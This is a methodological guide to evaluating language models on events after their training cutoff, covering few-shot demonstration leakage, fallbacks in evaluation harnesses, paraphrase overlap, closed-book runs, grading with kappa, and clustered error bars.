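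Drawing five demonstrations afresh from the pool for each question averages out such accidents. The tester should make all the draws before running any model and save the finished prompts, so that every model receives the same demonstrations with the same question. A difference between their scores then can't come from a luckier draw.

A tester who wants to score every question can draw the few-shot examples from the same dataset, leaving out only the question being asked. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation*, an older module that the AI company has since moved to another package, works this way. It picks examples at random and draws again if it picks the current question's row. Because it checks the row number, a second copy of the question elsewhere in the dataset can still end up in the prompt.

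Leaving out one question has other drawbacks:

- The prompt may contain a paraphrase of the question, or another question about the same event.
- The provider of a closed model receives the answers. With 620 questions and five demonstrations in each prompt, the average question appears in five other prompts, and more than 99% of the questions reach the provider at least once together with their answers. With a reserved pool, only the answers to the pool questions leave the tester's computer.
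- In a small set with few possible answers, the remaining questions are slightly unbalanced. If five of ten answers are "yes" and five are "no", the nine questions left over always include more of the wrong answer than of the right one. A model that followed the majority of nine demonstrations would score zero.

For these reasons, leaving out one question makes sense only when the set is too small to set aside a separate pool of examples. Even then, the tester should leave out every other question about the same event as well.

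### The rules in EleutherAI's harness

Most testers build their prompts with existing software. A common choice is lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI. Each test has a configuration file that names the parts of its dataset. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task*, the program scores the test part, or the validation part (also called the development part) if the file names no test part.

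The file can also name a source of demonstrations, but lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists that setting as empty by default. The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class* looks for demonstrations in this order:

1. The source that the file names for demonstrations, which can be a part of the dataset or a fixed list of examples.
2. The training part.
3. The validation part.
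4. The test part, with a warning in the log that this is "not recommended".

The program's rule for excluding the current question seems not to work after the fallback to the test part. If the demonstration source has the same name as the test part, the code passes the current question to the sampler, the component that draws the demonstrations, presumably so that the sampler can leave it out. After the fallback, the demonstrations come from the test part, but the setting for their source is still empty, so the names do not match. The sampler then cannot exclude the current question because it never receives it.

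An earlier version of the sampler handled this case better. It compared every demonstration with the current question and dropped a match even after the fallback, though this left the prompt one demonstration short.

The table shows what the current code appears to do when a tester asks for demonstrations.

| Parts named in the configuration file | Source of demonstrations | Does the program exclude the current question? |
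|---|---|---|
| Training and test | Training part | No need, if the parts do not overlap |
| Test, also named as the demonstration source | Test part | Yes |
| Test only | Test part | No |
| Validation only | Validation part, which it also scores | Yes, because both settings are empty and so match |
| Validation only, also named as the demonstration source | Validation part, which it also scores | No |

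In the last two cases, the program does not log the "not recommended" warning, because it never reaches the test part.

A tester can easily trigger the fallback by accident. The harness's tutorial includes a complete example configuration for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GSM8K has a training part, but the configuration names only the test part. It works as intended without demonstrations, but if a tester asks for five, the program will take them from the scored questions. Each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would then have only a 0.4% chance of appearing in its own prompt, and the effect would be too small to notice. In a test of 100 questions, the chance would be 5%.

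A tester can keep the few-shot examples out of the score by saving the demonstration pool and the scored set as separate files and declaring them as the training and test parts. To check for leaks, it is better to save all the prompts and have a short program test whether each scored question also appears among the examples in its prompt. The harness can print the first few prompts, but reading five will rarely reveal a leak that affects one question in a hundred.

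Testers who correct the pool and rerun the test should also clear the harness's stored prompts. The harness can save prompts to speed up later runs, and it looks them up by the test's name, the number of demonstrations and a few other settings. Those settings don't include the source of the demonstrations or the random seed, so the harness may reuse old prompts that still contain the leaks.

### Fallbacks in other programs

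Other evaluation programs have similar fallbacks. Hugging Face's Lighteval takes demonstrations from the scored questions if it finds none elsewhere. NVIDIA's evaluator uses the end of the scored dataset as a last resort and logs a warning that answers may leak into the prompt.

The code in NVIDIA's *feat(byob): add explicit few-shot dataset support* picks the demonstrations for a five-shot prompt from the last 20 questions of the dataset. A full run also scores all five demonstrations as test questions. Testers often limit a trial run to the first questions in the dataset, and such a run may never reach the demonstrations. The program draws the demonstrations once and puts the same ones before every question, so the formula above applies directly, with k = 5.

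A tester who has named a separate source of demonstrations can still end up with this fallback. If that source fails to load, perhaps because of a network fault, NVIDIA's program logs a warning and goes on to the next option. The same test could therefore leak in some runs but not others. Stopping with an error would be safer for a scored run.

In SB Intuitions' evaluation software FlexEval, *FewShotGenerator* compares each randomly drawn demonstration with the current question. If they are identical, it draws again, and after three failed attempts it ends the run with an error about a data leak. The check is off when the tester supplies fixed demonstrations. It catches only exact matches of the whole input record, so it would miss a copy of the question with a different reference number.

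### Why removing identical questions is not enough

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) showed how many repeats an exact comparison can miss. It covered Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the three datasets OpenAI used for GPT-3's closed-book tests. Each dataset's builders had split the questions at random, and no question appeared twice in exactly the same words.

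The researchers took 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each one, they listed up to 50 training questions with a similar answer, and three experts looked for paraphrases among them. A question counted as repeated if a training question asked the same thing and had the same answer. Two people both marked a sample of 100 and agreed in 93% of cases.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
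|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions with a paraphrase in the training part | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |
| Test questions whose answer appears in the training part | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 paraphrased pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words, such as a question about who "plays" a character's voice and one about who "does" it. A program that compares wording would find most of these. Another 14 pairs required some recognition of paraphrase, and 5 were harder. In one of the hard pairs, the answer to both questions is Lindisfarne, but the questions share few words. One is about the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived. The other is about the English island that has the same name as a folk-rock band and where Aidan founded a monastery in 653.

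Lewis and colleagues then compared how well several models did on repeated and new questions. The closed-book models were T5-11B (the largest T5 model) and BART. Both had been further trained on each dataset's training questions, and T5-11B on the development questions as well. The last column shows the results of a simple program that returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| Natural Questions, percentage correct | T5-11B | BART | Answer to the most similar training question |
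|---|---|---|---|
| All test questions | 36.6 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Paraphrase in the training part | 77.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Only the answer in the training part | 22.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Neither in the training part | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

T5-11B answered 77.2% of the repeated questions correctly but only 9.4% of those where neither the question nor the answer appeared in the training set. If the 1,000 questions are representative, repeated questions contributed about 25 of its 36.6 points, and its accuracy on all the other questions would be about 17%.

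The overlap also affects the comparison in the table near the start, where the same T5 model beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions. T5 had trained on about 88,000 questions from the dataset, including the paraphrases, whereas GPT-3's prompt contained only 64.

Copying probably explains only part of the gap between repeated and new questions. People tend to repeat questions about popular subjects, which models also know better from ordinary text. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the questions with no overlap, which would make those questions harder even without copying.

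Results on another dataset suggest that the overlap matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that only about 1% of the questions in their version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, had a counterpart in the training set. BART scored 1.5% on it, compared with 23% to 30% on the three older datasets. This comparison has the same weakness, because SQuAD's questions are about details of particular Wikipedia passages and would probably be harder for BART even with the same overlap.

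The models in these experiments learned the repeated questions through training. A paraphrase in the prompt should be at least as easy for a current model to use, because the answer is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall it.

If the pool is small, the tester can start from the answers, as the researchers did. A program lists every scored question that shares an accepted answer with a pool question, and a person reads the pairs. With 20 pool questions, this takes perhaps an hour. It would catch the Lindisfarne pair, which a comparison of wording would probably miss.

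The tester should also replace a pool question if its answer is the correct answer to a different scored question. If a demonstration gives the answer "Norway", a model that doesn't know which country won a competition may repeat "Norway" and be right by accident.

### Splitting by event and entity

A demonstration can help a model answer a test question about the same event, even if the two questions have different answers. In the running example, the question about the job cuts of 14 October does not name the new chief executive, but its answer shows that the company was making cuts. A model given that question as a demonstration may correctly guess that the new chief executive came from the finance department.

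The tester should therefore assign whole events, never single questions, to the pool or the scored set. SQuAD similarly splits its questions by whole Wikipedia article, which is probably the main reason so few of its test questions have a counterpart in the training set.

Events recorded separately can still be related. Suppose the new chief executive announced a takeover on 9 November. A demonstration that reads "Which company did Maria Keller agree to buy in November 2026, in her first deal as chief executive?" reveals the answer to the October question. To prevent this, the tester also puts all events that share a main entity on the same side of the split. A main entity is a person, organisation, competition or continuing story that an event is mainly about.

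The rule only needs to link events that share a central person, company, team or legal case. If the United States or the United Nations also counted as a main entity, nearly all political news would form a single group that the tester could not split.

Because the pool is small, the tester can draw its events at random and check each one against the rest, which is simpler than sorting all 310 events into groups. If a drawn event shares a main entity with an event in the scored set, the tester puts it back and draws another. Long-running stories are therefore less likely to be in the pool, which makes it less typical, but this does little harm because the tester doesn't score the pool.

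As a last check, a program can search every pool question and answer for every accepted answer in the scored set. It would find Maria Keller's name in the takeover question. It will also flag numbers such as "3" and names such as "France", which a person can quickly dismiss if they don't help answer a scored question.

### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

Some testers choose the few-shot examples most similar to each question, since these may improve the model's performance. This is the riskiest method for a factual test, because the most similar example is also the most likely to contain the answer.

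Lewis and colleagues built a program that answered each test question by copying the answer to the most similar training question, with no other stored knowledge. It correctly answered 26.7% of Natural Questions, 28.9% of TriviaQA and 26.4% of WebQuestions. On test questions that repeated a training question, its accuracy was between 69% and 82%. A language model given the same training question and answer as a demonstration could match these scores by copying.

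In the running example, suppose the tester leaves out only the current question and draws five demonstrations at random from the other 619. The prompt will then include the second question about the same event 0.8% of the time. If the tester instead chooses the demonstrations most similar to the current question, the prompt will include that second question nearly every time, since both questions name the same company and date.

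tianpan.co's *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* (2026), a blog post about software teams, describes how this can happen gradually. A team keeps its demonstrations and its test questions in the same file, and adds to the file whenever it wants more examples. Each improvement to the search for similar examples then raises the test score, although the product is no better for its users. The post gives a plausible account of the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is.

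Drawing few-shot examples from a reserved pool, split from the test questions by event and entity, removes most of the risk that an example will reveal a test answer. Even then, choosing examples for their similarity to the question has little benefit in a closed-book test, because the examples only have to show the form of the answer. Randomly chosen examples do that just as well and give every question the same kind of help.

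### Tuning the prompt on scored questions

Scored questions can also influence the prompt without appearing in it. Suppose a tester tries 12 wordings of the instruction on the scored set and reports the best result. The tester has used the answers to choose the prompt, so the reported score will overestimate the model's accuracy on new questions.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured how much such choices matter. The researchers used LAMA, a factual recall test in which a model completes sentences, such as one about Dante's birthplace. LAMA covers 41 kinds of fact, and they had an average of 12 wordings for each. They gave nine models, from a very small one to the largest GPT-3, five solved examples with each question.

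They then compared two ways of choosing a wording. One used many extra questions with known answers, as earlier researchers had done. The other used only the five solved examples. In one version of the second method, the model saw four of the examples and had to predict the fifth answer. The researchers repeated this, leaving out a different example each time, and chose the wording under which the model gave the correct answers the highest probability.

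The wordings chosen from five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than the best wording. They were only a little better than a random choice, closing 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, the method picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well models learn from a few examples, because researchers had used many more examples to find a good prompt. A factual test has a somewhat different purpose, so the tester can use many questions to find a clear prompt, as long as none of them are in the scored set. Brown and colleagues did this where they could, choosing the number of demonstrations on a development set.

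Part of a winning prompt's lead is luck, and the size of that part is easy to estimate. If a model's true accuracy is 4%, its score on 600 questions typically varies by about 0.8 points:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 600) ≈ 0.008.

If all 12 prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the 12 results will on average be about 1.6 standard errors, or 1.3 points, above the true value. The tester would then report 5.3% instead of 4%. That error is larger than the 0.8 points from five copied answers. The real effect would be smaller, since a model tends to get the same questions right whatever the wording.

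The same applies to other results. For example, a tester who picks the prompt that produces the fewest made-up answers on the scored set will underestimate how often the model makes things up.

When the tester in the running example reduced 940 good questions to 620, some events had only one question left and dropped out. The tester can keep those questions for a pilot to try out prompts, since they come from the same window and passed the same review but cover events outside the scored set. The tester should fix the final prompt wording, the number of demonstrations and the rule for choosing them before any model answers a scored question.

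The demonstration pool itself is too small for this job. With 20 questions, a single lucky answer changes the score by 5 points.

### What demonstrations reveal about recent events

Few-shot examples do little harm in a test of older knowledge if they are separate from the scored questions, but in a post-cutoff test even separate examples give the model new information. For example, five solved questions about autumn 2026 give a model with a January cutoff five facts about events since then and show that its knowledge is months out of date.

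Most scored questions already contain a date, so the demonstrations add little information about timing. Their facts matter more, because a demonstration about a regional election won by the opposition could help a model guess the result of a national election a few weeks later. A split by entity might not link the two elections because they have no candidates in common. The tester can reduce this risk by choosing small, self-contained events for the demonstration pool, such as a museum's purchase of a painting.

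Demonstrations about older facts avoid the problem because they give the model no new information. They have to resemble the scored questions, with full names, dates and the same types of answer, or the model may treat the scored questions as a different sort of task. They also need the same check for shared entities, since a demonstration may name a company's old chief executive when the answer to a scored question is the new one.

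### How demonstrations affect guessing and abstention

Demonstrations show a model what sort of response to give, including whether to decline to answer. If five demonstrations in a row give a specific answer, the model may follow the pattern and guess at a sixth question that it would otherwise have declined. If all five end with "I don't know", the model may repeat that phrase for every question, including those it could answer.

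| Demonstrations | What they reveal | Likely effect on questions about unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The instruction and the model's own habits decide |
| Older facts with correct answers | The form of the answer | More guesses |
| Recent facts with correct answers | The form of the answer and some recent news | More guesses, some of them better informed |
| Recent facts with "I don't know" | That declining is acceptable | More abstentions |
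| Older facts with answers and recent facts with "I don't know" | A rule for when to decline | More abstentions on anything with a recent date |

The effects in the last column are predictions, and their size surely differs between models. A base model, which continues the text, will probably follow the pattern closely. A model with extensive post-training may give more weight to an instruction that allows it to decline. Demonstrations greatly raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, so there is good reason to expect sizeable effects in some cases.

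Suppose a model that cannot know any of the answers responds as follows to 600 questions.

| | Abstentions | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 420 (70%) | 156 (26%) | 24 (4%) |
| Five demonstrations with answers | 240 (40%) | 318 (53%) | 42 (7%) |

In this invented case, the share of made-up answers doubles and the guess rate rises from 4% to 7%. The demonstrations have made the model answer more often but not guess better, since its accuracy when it does answer falls slightly, from 13% to 12%. Someone who compared the two guess rates without checking how often the model abstained could mistake the increase for a leak.

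A guess rate therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it. If the tester uses older models to estimate how often a newer one guesses correctly, all of them should be given the same few-shot examples. Comparisons with published results also require the same examples, so an abstention rate measured with five examples cannot be compared with one measured with none.

Few-shot examples that answer the older questions and decline the recent ones, as in the last row of the first table, teach the model to use the date as a signal, even though an honest model would respond the same way. A model could then decline every question from autumn 2026 without being able to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and the test would mostly measure how well it follows the examples.

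Whether to use few-shot examples depends on what the test measures. They help in a test of stored knowledge because they show the form of the answer, and it does no harm if they also encourage the model to try. In a test of whether a model makes up answers, a plain instruction that allows it to decline is usually better. Examples are worth adding only if the models misunderstand the format without them, for example by writing a paragraph where the scorer expects a name.

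### Reserving ten events for Models A, B and C

The tester draws 10 of the 310 events at random for the demonstration pool and replaces any that share a main entity with a scored event. Each event has two questions, so the pool has 20 questions and the scored set has 600. The tester then runs the checks for shared answers and for answers that appear in the text of the pool.

When a prompt needs five demonstrations, the tester draws five of the ten events and takes one question from each. Two questions about the same event would add less variety and reveal more about that event. This gives more than 8,000 combinations, more than enough for 600 prompts.

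The tester next runs all three models on the pilot questions, once without demonstrations and once with five, and chooses between the two versions using a rule written in advance. The rule might be to leave the demonstrations out unless more than 5% of the responses without them are unreadable to the scorer. If the demonstrations change the abstention rate a lot in the pilot, the tester reports that along with the main result.

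The pool may turn out to be unnecessary, but reducing the scored set from 620 questions to 600 makes the margin of error less than 2% wider. Setting the events aside later would be riskier, because by then the tester would have seen which questions the models got right.

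## Running and scoring the test

Models A, B and C cannot have trained on the events behind the 600 scored questions, but a search engine can find the answers. If a model can use one, the test measures its searching. On *SimpleQA Verified*, for example, the best of 13 models scored 55.6 out of 100 without tools, while performance with tools was nearly perfect.

### Keeping the run closed-book

The tester should settle five things before the first question goes out.

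- Tools: the request should contain no search tool at all, because an offline setting is not enough. OpenAI offers a search mode that uses only cached material, which could still include news from the autumn. Preview versions of the tool ignore the setting and go online anyway.
- Version: the tester requests a fixed version by its full name.
- Memory: each question goes in a new request, from an account with no saved preferences or past chats. In a shared conversation, the question about a company's job cuts could help with the one about its new chief executive.
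- System prompt: it should contain no facts from after the models' cutoffs. Every model should get today's date or none should, since dates may affect abstention.
- Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word: it should stay at its normal setting.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results, as many testers do, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score noisier. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. If it gets each question either always right or always wrong at temperature zero, the variance of the average score is three times the minimum achievable at the original temperature. Asking each question twice at the original temperature and averaging the results cuts the variance by a third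 compared with asking once. A tester who asks 600 questions twice must still count them as 600 questions, not 1,200.

The tester should check that search was off by looking for search calls in the saved responses, rather than by looking at the bill. Google charges separately for searches by its Gemini models, but the first 5,000 each month are free. A run of 600 questions with search on by mistake could make eight searches per question and cost nothing extra.

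### What a hosted model might look up unseen

A customer who uses a model through its developer's service may be using more than a language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists web search, knowledge bases, hidden system prompts, filters and user customisation among the possible additions. The customer sees only the final text and cannot tell which part supplied the answer.

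*LiveBrowseComp* argues that if a model answers correctly with all tools removed, the answer cannot have come from retrieval. However, the tester can remove only the tools they control, and must rely on the provider's assurance that there are no others.

If a model's weights are open, the tester can run it outside the developer's service. Model C, for example, could run offline on the tester's own computer while the developer's hosted version answers the same prompts. If the hosted version gets 30% right and the local copy 4%, the hosted one has probably looked things up. Renting the model from a second company is easier but gives weaker evidence, since that company may add components of its own. Small gaps mean little either way, because hardware, software and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) can all change a model's output, as Michaelov and colleagues note.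 These differences would not, however, supply a fact the model never learned, such as the name of a chief executive appointed in October.

This comparison is not possible for Models A and B, but the questions provide a partial check. A model whose weights were fixed before September cannot have learned about October's appointments in training, so a high score would mean that the service had retrieved text or that the weights were newer than the model's name suggested.

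The tester can run the pilot questions once with search turned on to see how much retrieval raises scores. On the older BrowseComp questions, search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points. A score of 4% therefore makes routine retrieval unlikely, though it cannot rule out an occasional lookup.

### How test questions reach developers

Sending a question to a model does not change its weights, but the provider may store the question and train a later model on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year of ChatGPT, and found that 90 had used the chat website, where OpenAI's terms permitted training on users' content. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, including almost all the items in just over half of the datasets. Several of the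 papers had also sent the correct answers.

The survey counts the data OpenAI was allowed to train on, which may be far more than it used. Most of the papers also appeared before or soon after March 2023, when OpenAI released an API (a service for sending requests from software) for ChatGPT's models. Some researchers kept using the ChatGPT website for months afterwards, often because it was free. Reiter points out in *I'm very worried about data contamination* that one careless researcher can spoil a dataset for everyone else.

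Current terms differ more between types of account than between companies.

| Service | Can the company train on the prompts? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Logs for detecting abuse normally last up to 30 days |
| Gemini API, free tier | Yes | Human reviewers may read the content |
| Gemini API, paid tier | No | Search is available as an extra |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user allows it or sends feedback, or if a safety check flags the chat | Five years' storage if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
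| Anthropic API | Only if the customer joins a partner programme, sends feedback or opts in | |

The entry on human reviewers comes from a 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. The rules for Claude's consumer plans are in Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, and Anthropic publishes its commercial rules separately. Under both the consumer and commercial rules, clicking the thumbs-up button gives Anthropic permission to train on the material, so a tester should never rate a response.

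Google does not offer search for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the free tier, which removes the risk of the model searching for answers during the test. However, Google can use questions submitted on that tier to develop its products.

A provider that is barred from training on the questions may still keep them. OpenAI keeps data from its evaluation and batch services until the customer deletes it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will keep no prompts or responses after processing a request, but customers need its approval first. A tester cannot verify any of these promises. This matters mainly if the tester wants to reuse the questions.

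### Correct, wrong or abstained

A score that counts only correct answers gives "I don't know" the same zero as an invented name. In *SimpleQA Verified*, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both answered 10.2% of the questions correctly. But GPT-5 Nano answered 32.0% of them incorrectly and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 73.8%, because Gemini attempted twice as many.

*SimpleQA Verified* therefore sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. For C correct answers, N questions and T attempts, this simplifies to

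F1 = 2C / (N + T).

F1 can also obscure how often a model invents answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and was wrong on 16.3% of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2 and was wrong on 69.1%. The formula also rewards unlikely guesses, since one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. In a post-cutoff test with an F1 of 6%, a guess with a 4% chance of being right would raise the expected score. A tester who cares about invented answers should report the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, and treat F1 as an extra at most.

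The grading rules need to cover responses that are neither a plain answer nor a plain refusal. The table applies the rules from *SimpleQA Verified* to a question about whom a company appointed as chief executive on 14 October 2026. The correct answer is Maria Keller.

| Response | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Maria Keller, but I'm not sure | Correct | It settles on one answer, which is right |
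| I think it was Jonas Brandt | Wrong | Doubt does not excuse a wrong answer |
| Either Maria Keller or Jonas Brandt | Abstained | It does not settle on one |
| The company has not changed its chief executive | Wrong | It contradicts the answer |
| My training data do not cover October 2026 | Abstained | It makes no claim about the appointment |

The fourth response is a denial rather than an invented name. If there are many denials, the tester should list them separately, as the Minecraft study did.

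The answer key gives an accepted range for each numerical answer. Counts up to 50 usually have to be exact, figures up to 10,000 can be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. If the company cut 1,200 jobs, then 1,190 is correct and 900 is wrong. "More than 1,000" counts as an abstention, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the answer.

Other tests use the same three grades with different rules. *Cortex* (2026), a study of moving information from the prompt into a model's weights, marks an answer wrong if it adds any false claim. *SimpleQA Verified* ignores additions unless they contradict the reference answer, so it would accept a response that named Maria Keller but made up her previous employer, which *Cortex* would mark wrong. The stricter rule catches more made-up details, but the grader would need a source to check each one, so the looser rule is more practical for short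 answers.

### Checking the grader

Three models produce 1,800 responses, and most testers would use another model to grade them. A hosted grader receives every question together with its answer, which is the worst kind of leak in the survey by Balloccu and colleagues. Running an open model on the tester's own computer avoids this leak. The events may also be missing from the grader's training data, so the tester should instruct it to accept the reference answer even if that answer seems false.

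Two people then need to check the grader's work by grading a random sample of perhaps 200 responses, without seeing the model's name, the grader's decisions or each other's. The simplest comparison is the share of responses on which a person and the grader agree, but this can mislead. If 4% of responses are correct, a grader that never marks anything correct will still agree with a perfect human grader 96% of the time on whether a response is correct.

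Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each grade. Suppose two graders each mark 4% of responses as correct, 36% as wrong and 60% as abstentions. If they assigned grades at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.04² + 0.36² + 0.60² = 49% of responses. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.90. The useless grader in the previous paragraph would have a kappa of 0.

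In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a person and a model grader agreed on 39 of 50 labels (78%). Kappa was only 0.633, which implies that chance alone would have produced 40% agreement.

These figures can be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between people on 1,994 items, and 27 of the 54 model graders it tested did about as well. Short factual answers are probably easier to grade than most. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader agreed with a human on 98% of responses to questions with a single answer.

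A kappa may also be slightly too high. Pęzik and colleagues adjusted their grader's temperature to get the best agreement with people, apparently on the same 500 questions they used to calculate their reported kappas. A fresh sample of questions would have given a fairer estimate.

Kappa does not show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the model grader was too strict. It marked 62.1% of answers correct, while human graders marked 72.0% correct. Of all the answers, 10.8% were accepted by people but rejected by the model, and 0.9% were rejected by people but accepted by the model.

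In a post-cutoff test, a grader that is too lenient is worse than one that is too strict, because nearly all attempts are wrong and every wrong answer it passes looks like knowledge the model should not have. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of Brazilian university entrance questions, had a slightly lenient grader and considers leniency the better error when ranking models. Even the strict legal grader passed about 3% of the answers that people had judged wrong. At that rate, 7 of 216 wrong answers would be marked correct, which could raise a true total of 24 correct answers to 31.

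The problem is easy to fix in a test like this one, because a person can read the few responses marked correct and use the random sample to check the rest.

### Error bars when questions come in pairs

Suppose Model A's graded responses are as follows.

| Grade | Responses | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 4% |
| Wrong | 216 | 36% |
| Abstained | 360 | 60% |

The model answered 24 of the 600 questions correctly, an accuracy of 4%. It invented answers to 216 (36%), counting every wrong answer as invented. Of the 240 questions it attempted, it got 10% right.

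These results come from one sample of 600 questions, and another sample from the same period would have given slightly different results. For answers that score 0 or 1, Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation, as √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 4% accuracy and 600 questions, the standard error is 0.8 points, the same figure as in the comparison of 12 prompts. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 1.6 points here.

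This calculation treats the 600 questions as independent, but they come in pairs about 300 events, and a model that guesses one answer may be more likely to guess the other. The second question about an event therefore adds less information than a question about a new event would.

If each score has variance v and the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(v + v + 2ρv) / 4 = (v/2)(1 + ρ).

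Without correlation the variance would be v/2, so pairing multiplies it by 1 + ρ. For groups of m questions, the multiplier is 1 + ρ(m − 1), which the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026) recommends it for language model tests. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of paired questions is 1.5 times as large, so the standard error grows by a factor of √1.5 to 0.98 points and the interval widens to ±1.9 points.

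The tester can estimate the correlation from the results. Suppose Model A got both questions right for 6 events and one right for 12 others, which makes 24 correct answers. With independent questions, it would have got both right for only about 0.5 events (300 × 0.04²). The correlation is

(6/300 − 0.04²) / (0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.48,

and the interval is again ±1.9. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors gives the same result directly from the scores and also works for groups of different sizes. On two reading tests and a multilingual arithmetic test, it gave standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times the simple ones.

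*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits a statistical model in which all questions in a group share one random effect. This matches Miller's approach if the correlation is similar in every group, but Miller's works better if some events are much easier to guess than others.

Both intervals are symmetrical, which is not quite right for a score close to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. With a variance 1.5 times as large, the 600 paired questions carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for proportions, then runs from 2.5% to 6.4%, compared with 2.1% to 5.9% for the symmetrical one. The difference is modest here but would matter in a set of 100 questions.

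The main result, the share of invented answers, has a simple interval of ±3.8 points at 36%, which widens to ±4.7 points with the same correlation.

When two models answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose Model B invented answers to 30% of the questions, and the difference between the models is 6 points. Treating the results as separate samples would give an interval of ±6.5 points around that difference, so the interval would include zero. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 because they tend to invent answers to the same questions, comparing them by question narrows the interval to ±4.6 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both intervals include the allowance for paired questions.

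### What to publish

Readers often cannot repeat a test of a hosted model, because companies change their models and eventually withdraw them. Michaelov and colleagues cite two 2023 versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose performance on recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60%. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. Even so, Balloccu and colleagues found that only 40% of the peer-reviewed papers in their survey, and 23% of the others, reported the model version used.

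A report on the run should therefore include:

- Dates: when the question window opened and closed, when each model ran, and when the tester downloaded any open weights.
- Versions: each model's full name, reported cutoff and release date, the company that hosted it, and the precision and software for local copies.
- Prompts: the exact wording, including the system prompt, with the temperature and the tool and reasoning settings.
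- Demonstrations: the whole pool and the rule for drawing from it, or a statement that there were none.
- Exclusions: every question or response left out, with the reason and whether the tester had already seen the results. This includes responses that failed or that a provider's filter blocked.
- Grading: the rules, the grader's version and prompt, and a table of its grades against the human ones.
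- Results: the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained responses, with the numbers of questions and events and the standard errors.
- Exposure: which companies received the questions, which also received answers, and under what terms.

The report should include the raw responses so that others can grade them by different rules after the models are no longer available. A tester who wants to reuse the questions can publish a random sample of questions and responses and keep the rest private.

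## Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A tester with dated questions can split them at a model's training cutoff and compare the two scores. Researchers often take a lower score after the cutoff as evidence of contamination before it. They reason that if the two sets are equally hard, a model that trained on neither should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the earlier set must come from contamination.

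*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, and 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their cutoffs. The researchers saw this as confirming a widespread risk of contamination. But retrieved medical texts restored much of the lost performance, which the researchers attributed to gaps in the models' knowledge. If so, scores could have dropped even if no cases had leaked into the training data, because a model cannot apply a treatment guideline that came out after its training ended.

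### Factual scores fall without any leak

Scores on a closed-book factual test fall after the model's training cutoff by design, because the model may have read about earlier events but cannot have read about later ones. In the FutureBench probe, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 73 points lower on questions about events after its cutoff than on questions about earlier events, although it had probably trained on none of the questions.

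In other tests leaked questions may well contribute, but the size of the fall doesn't reveal how much. Suppose a model knows a share k of the earlier facts, has memorised the answers to a random share c of the earlier questions, and guesses the rest correctly at a rate g. Its expected score on the earlier questions is

c + (1 − c)(k + (1 − k)g),

and its expected score on the later ones is g. With a guess rate of 4%, a model that knows 60% of the facts and has memorised no questions scores 62% before the cutoff and 4% after it. A model that knows only 50% of the facts but has memorised 21% of the questions gets the same two scores.

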